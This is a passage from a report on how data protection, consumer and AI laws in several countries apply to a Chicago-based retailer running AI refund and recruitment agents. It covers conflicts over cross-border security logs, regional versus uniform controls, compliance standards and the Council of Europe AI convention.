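| Law | What brings a company under it | The Chicago parent |
|---|---|---|
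| UK GDPR | A UK establishment, or offering goods to people there or monitoring them | Covered; answers to the ICO |
| UK consumer law | Doing business in the UK or directing it at consumers there | Covered; answers to the CMA |
| Singapore's data protection law | Collecting, using or disclosing personal data in Singapore, with or without an office | Probably covered; answers to the data protection regulator |
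| US FTC Act | Foreseeable injury in the United States, or material conduct there | Covered; answers to the FTC |
| California's privacy law | Doing business in the state and meeting a size or data threshold | Covered if it does business there |
| Colorado's AI law | Important decisions about people in the state | Covered if it recruits there |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Conduct anywhere that affects the Korean market or users | Not covered until it serves Korean users |
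| China's data protection law | Handling data in China, or serving people there or analysing their behaviour from abroad | Not covered until it serves people in China |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering generative AI to the public in China | Not covered until it offers the agent there |

The UK's monitoring test can apply to a company that sells nothing in the country. In October 2025, a British tribunal held that the UK GDPR could cover Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no UK office or clients, because its work related to monitoring people's behaviour.

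The FTC Act can protect people abroad. If a parent company's poor security decisions in Chicago injured customers in Cork, the FTC could treat those decisions as material conduct in the United States. The parent could therefore face both the FTC and European regulators over a leak that affected no Americans.

South Korea's test is based on effects rather than use, so it would cover the stock-figure example more easily than the EU's test. If the parent offered its refund agent to Korean customers, it would probably also need a local representative. One threshold for that duty is annual sales of 1 trillion won (roughly €600 million), and the retailer's sales are much higher.

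A law can apply to a firm and still be hard to enforce against it. Several EU data protection authorities have fined Clearview, which has resisted paying. The retailer would find it harder to resist, because it has a subsidiary, stock and bank accounts in Dublin.

### Where the laws conflict

Most differences between these laws still let a company comply with all of them. If one regulator requires a report within 24 hours and another within 72, the retailer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 24. The laws conflict when obeying one means breaking another, or when one prevents a security measure the company needs. With agents, this happens mainly when data crosses borders.

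A security team in Chicago has good reason to want one log for the whole group. The same hidden instruction might appear in an email logged in Cork on Monday and another logged in Leeds on Tuesday, and neither would look like part of a campaign by itself. But the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. Storing the log in Dublin does not avoid this restriction, because opening it from Chicago also counts as a transfer.

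The parent can receive the data if it has certified itself under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the claimant appealed, and the Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors. The group should therefore also have the Commission's standard contractual clauses ready, with an assessment of the risk that the US government could access the data.

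The firm can also send less data. The Dublin office could keep the full emails and send the Chicago office only the hidden instruction, the tool calls and a code for each customer. The Chicago office could still recognise the campaign. The transfer rules would probably still apply to the coded records, but a leak in Chicago would do less harm.

China requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle very large amounts of personal data, to store that data in the country. It eased the rules for smaller transfers in 2024. A company can now generally export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without an official procedure, but exporting data on more than a million requires a government security assessment. A single shop in Shanghai could probably add its records to the Chicago log, but a national chain would struggle to.

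Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also limited access from China to bulk sensitive data about Americans. A shared log that staff in both countries could read might break American rules as well as Chinese ones. A separate Chinese system is safer. The retailer would probably need one anyway, because leading American model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China.

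After a leak, the parent company's lawyers might commission a confidential report on what went wrong. European regulators can demand information about the leak, and American claimants can ask a court for the report itself. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. The bank's lawyers had been involved, but the court ordered disclosure because it found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons.

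Suppose an American court orders the parent company to produce its Dublin subsidiary's logs. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order that is not based on an international agreement does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. But the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against disclosure does not prevent an American court from ordering it. The group could usually avoid this conflict by removing names and addresses from the logs, or by relying on another legal ground in the GDPR.

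Chinese law requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies any data stored in China. The rule applies whether or not the data identifies anyone, so redacting logs would not remove the need for approval.

After an incident, the retailer can write a factual timeline without personal data, which it could give to any regulator, and a separate document containing its lawyers' advice. It would keep the original evidence in the region where it stores the agent's records, so that one court order would not automatically reach everything.

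### One set of controls or several?

A company can apply the strictest rule everywhere or build a separate version of its agent for each region.

A single version is cheaper to test. If the supplier updates the model six times a year and each round of tests costs €5,000 per version, testing one version costs €30,000 a year and testing four costs €120,000. Separate versions can also weaken security. If the Singapore version has looser permissions but uses the same order database, a fraudster can use it to attack Irish customers.

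Some companies have taken this approach to privacy. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR to its consumer customers worldwide. Extending the AI Act's duties worldwide might also be affordable. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that human oversight would cost users of high-risk AI about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That estimate predates today's agents, and a large employer would probably pay more.

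No single version is the strictest in every respect. Keeping logs for a long time helps investigators but may break the GDPR's limits. Following other strict rules everywhere is lawful but costs money. UK law would let the agent reject applicants in Manchester without a recruiter, with certain safeguards. If the retailer had a recruiter spend three minutes on each of 20,000 British applications, to match its Irish procedure, it would pay about €25,000 a year at €25 an hour. It might still do so, because a recruiter could catch unfair rejections before anyone complained.

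A firm may also withhold a product or feature from a region instead of offering a regional version. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, more than 1,000 American news websites, including the *Chicago Tribune*, blocked European visitors. In 2024, Apple held back its new AI features from iPhones in the EU, citing competition law, and released most of them there the following spring. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts. It released a limited version there in March 2025.

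These cases show that regulation can delay products, but they are poor evidence about deployers' security duties. The disputes concerned privacy and competition, and companies in a dispute with a regulator have a reason to blame the rules for a delay. A retailer that withheld its refund agent from Ireland would still have to process Irish refunds with staff or older software, and the GDPR would apply to that processing too.

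The retailer should use the same permissions, payment limits, attack tests and off switch everywhere, because a weakness in one country can expose customers in another and none of these laws forbids such controls. Notices, human review, retention periods, storage and incident reports can vary by country, though the retailer could standardise some of these where the cost is low. For example, it could tell every applicant about the recruitment agent, because Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in hiring since January 2026.

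### Shared standards and mappings

Standards can reduce repeated work. If the retailer follows ISO/IEC 42001, it can show the same risk assessments, audit reports and list of responsible managers to regulators in Dublin, London and Singapore. But none of those regulators has to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance. A provider that wants the AI Act's presumption of conformity for its quality management needs to follow a separate European standard, EN 18286.

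A mapping, often called a crosswalk, is a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another. NIST has published mappings between its AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business. A retailer that has documented its supplier checks under NIST's framework can use these tables to find where the same evidence belongs in the others.

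A match in a mapping means only that two documents cover the same subject, so someone still has to compare the details. Both may call for logs, for example, while only one sets a minimum period for keeping them. A mapping also cannot show which group company is the deployer, which authority is in charge or whether the logs may leave the country.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first international treaty on AI designed to be legally binding. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, but China has not. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, which had not happened by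 the end of 2025.

Even once in force, the convention would impose no direct duties on the retailer, because it binds governments. They must apply its principles to public authorities and to private companies acting on those authorities' behalf. They must also address AI risks from other companies, but may choose how. Governments must take measures to promote reliable AI, and these "could include" quality and security requirements. The EU intends to meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act.

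The convention may gradually bring national laws closer, since governments that join must report on what they have done and cooperate with one another. It does not set a common deadline for incident reports, allow data to move between countries or require one country to accept another's audits. A government could comply with the convention without applying any AI-specific security rules to an ordinary refund agent.
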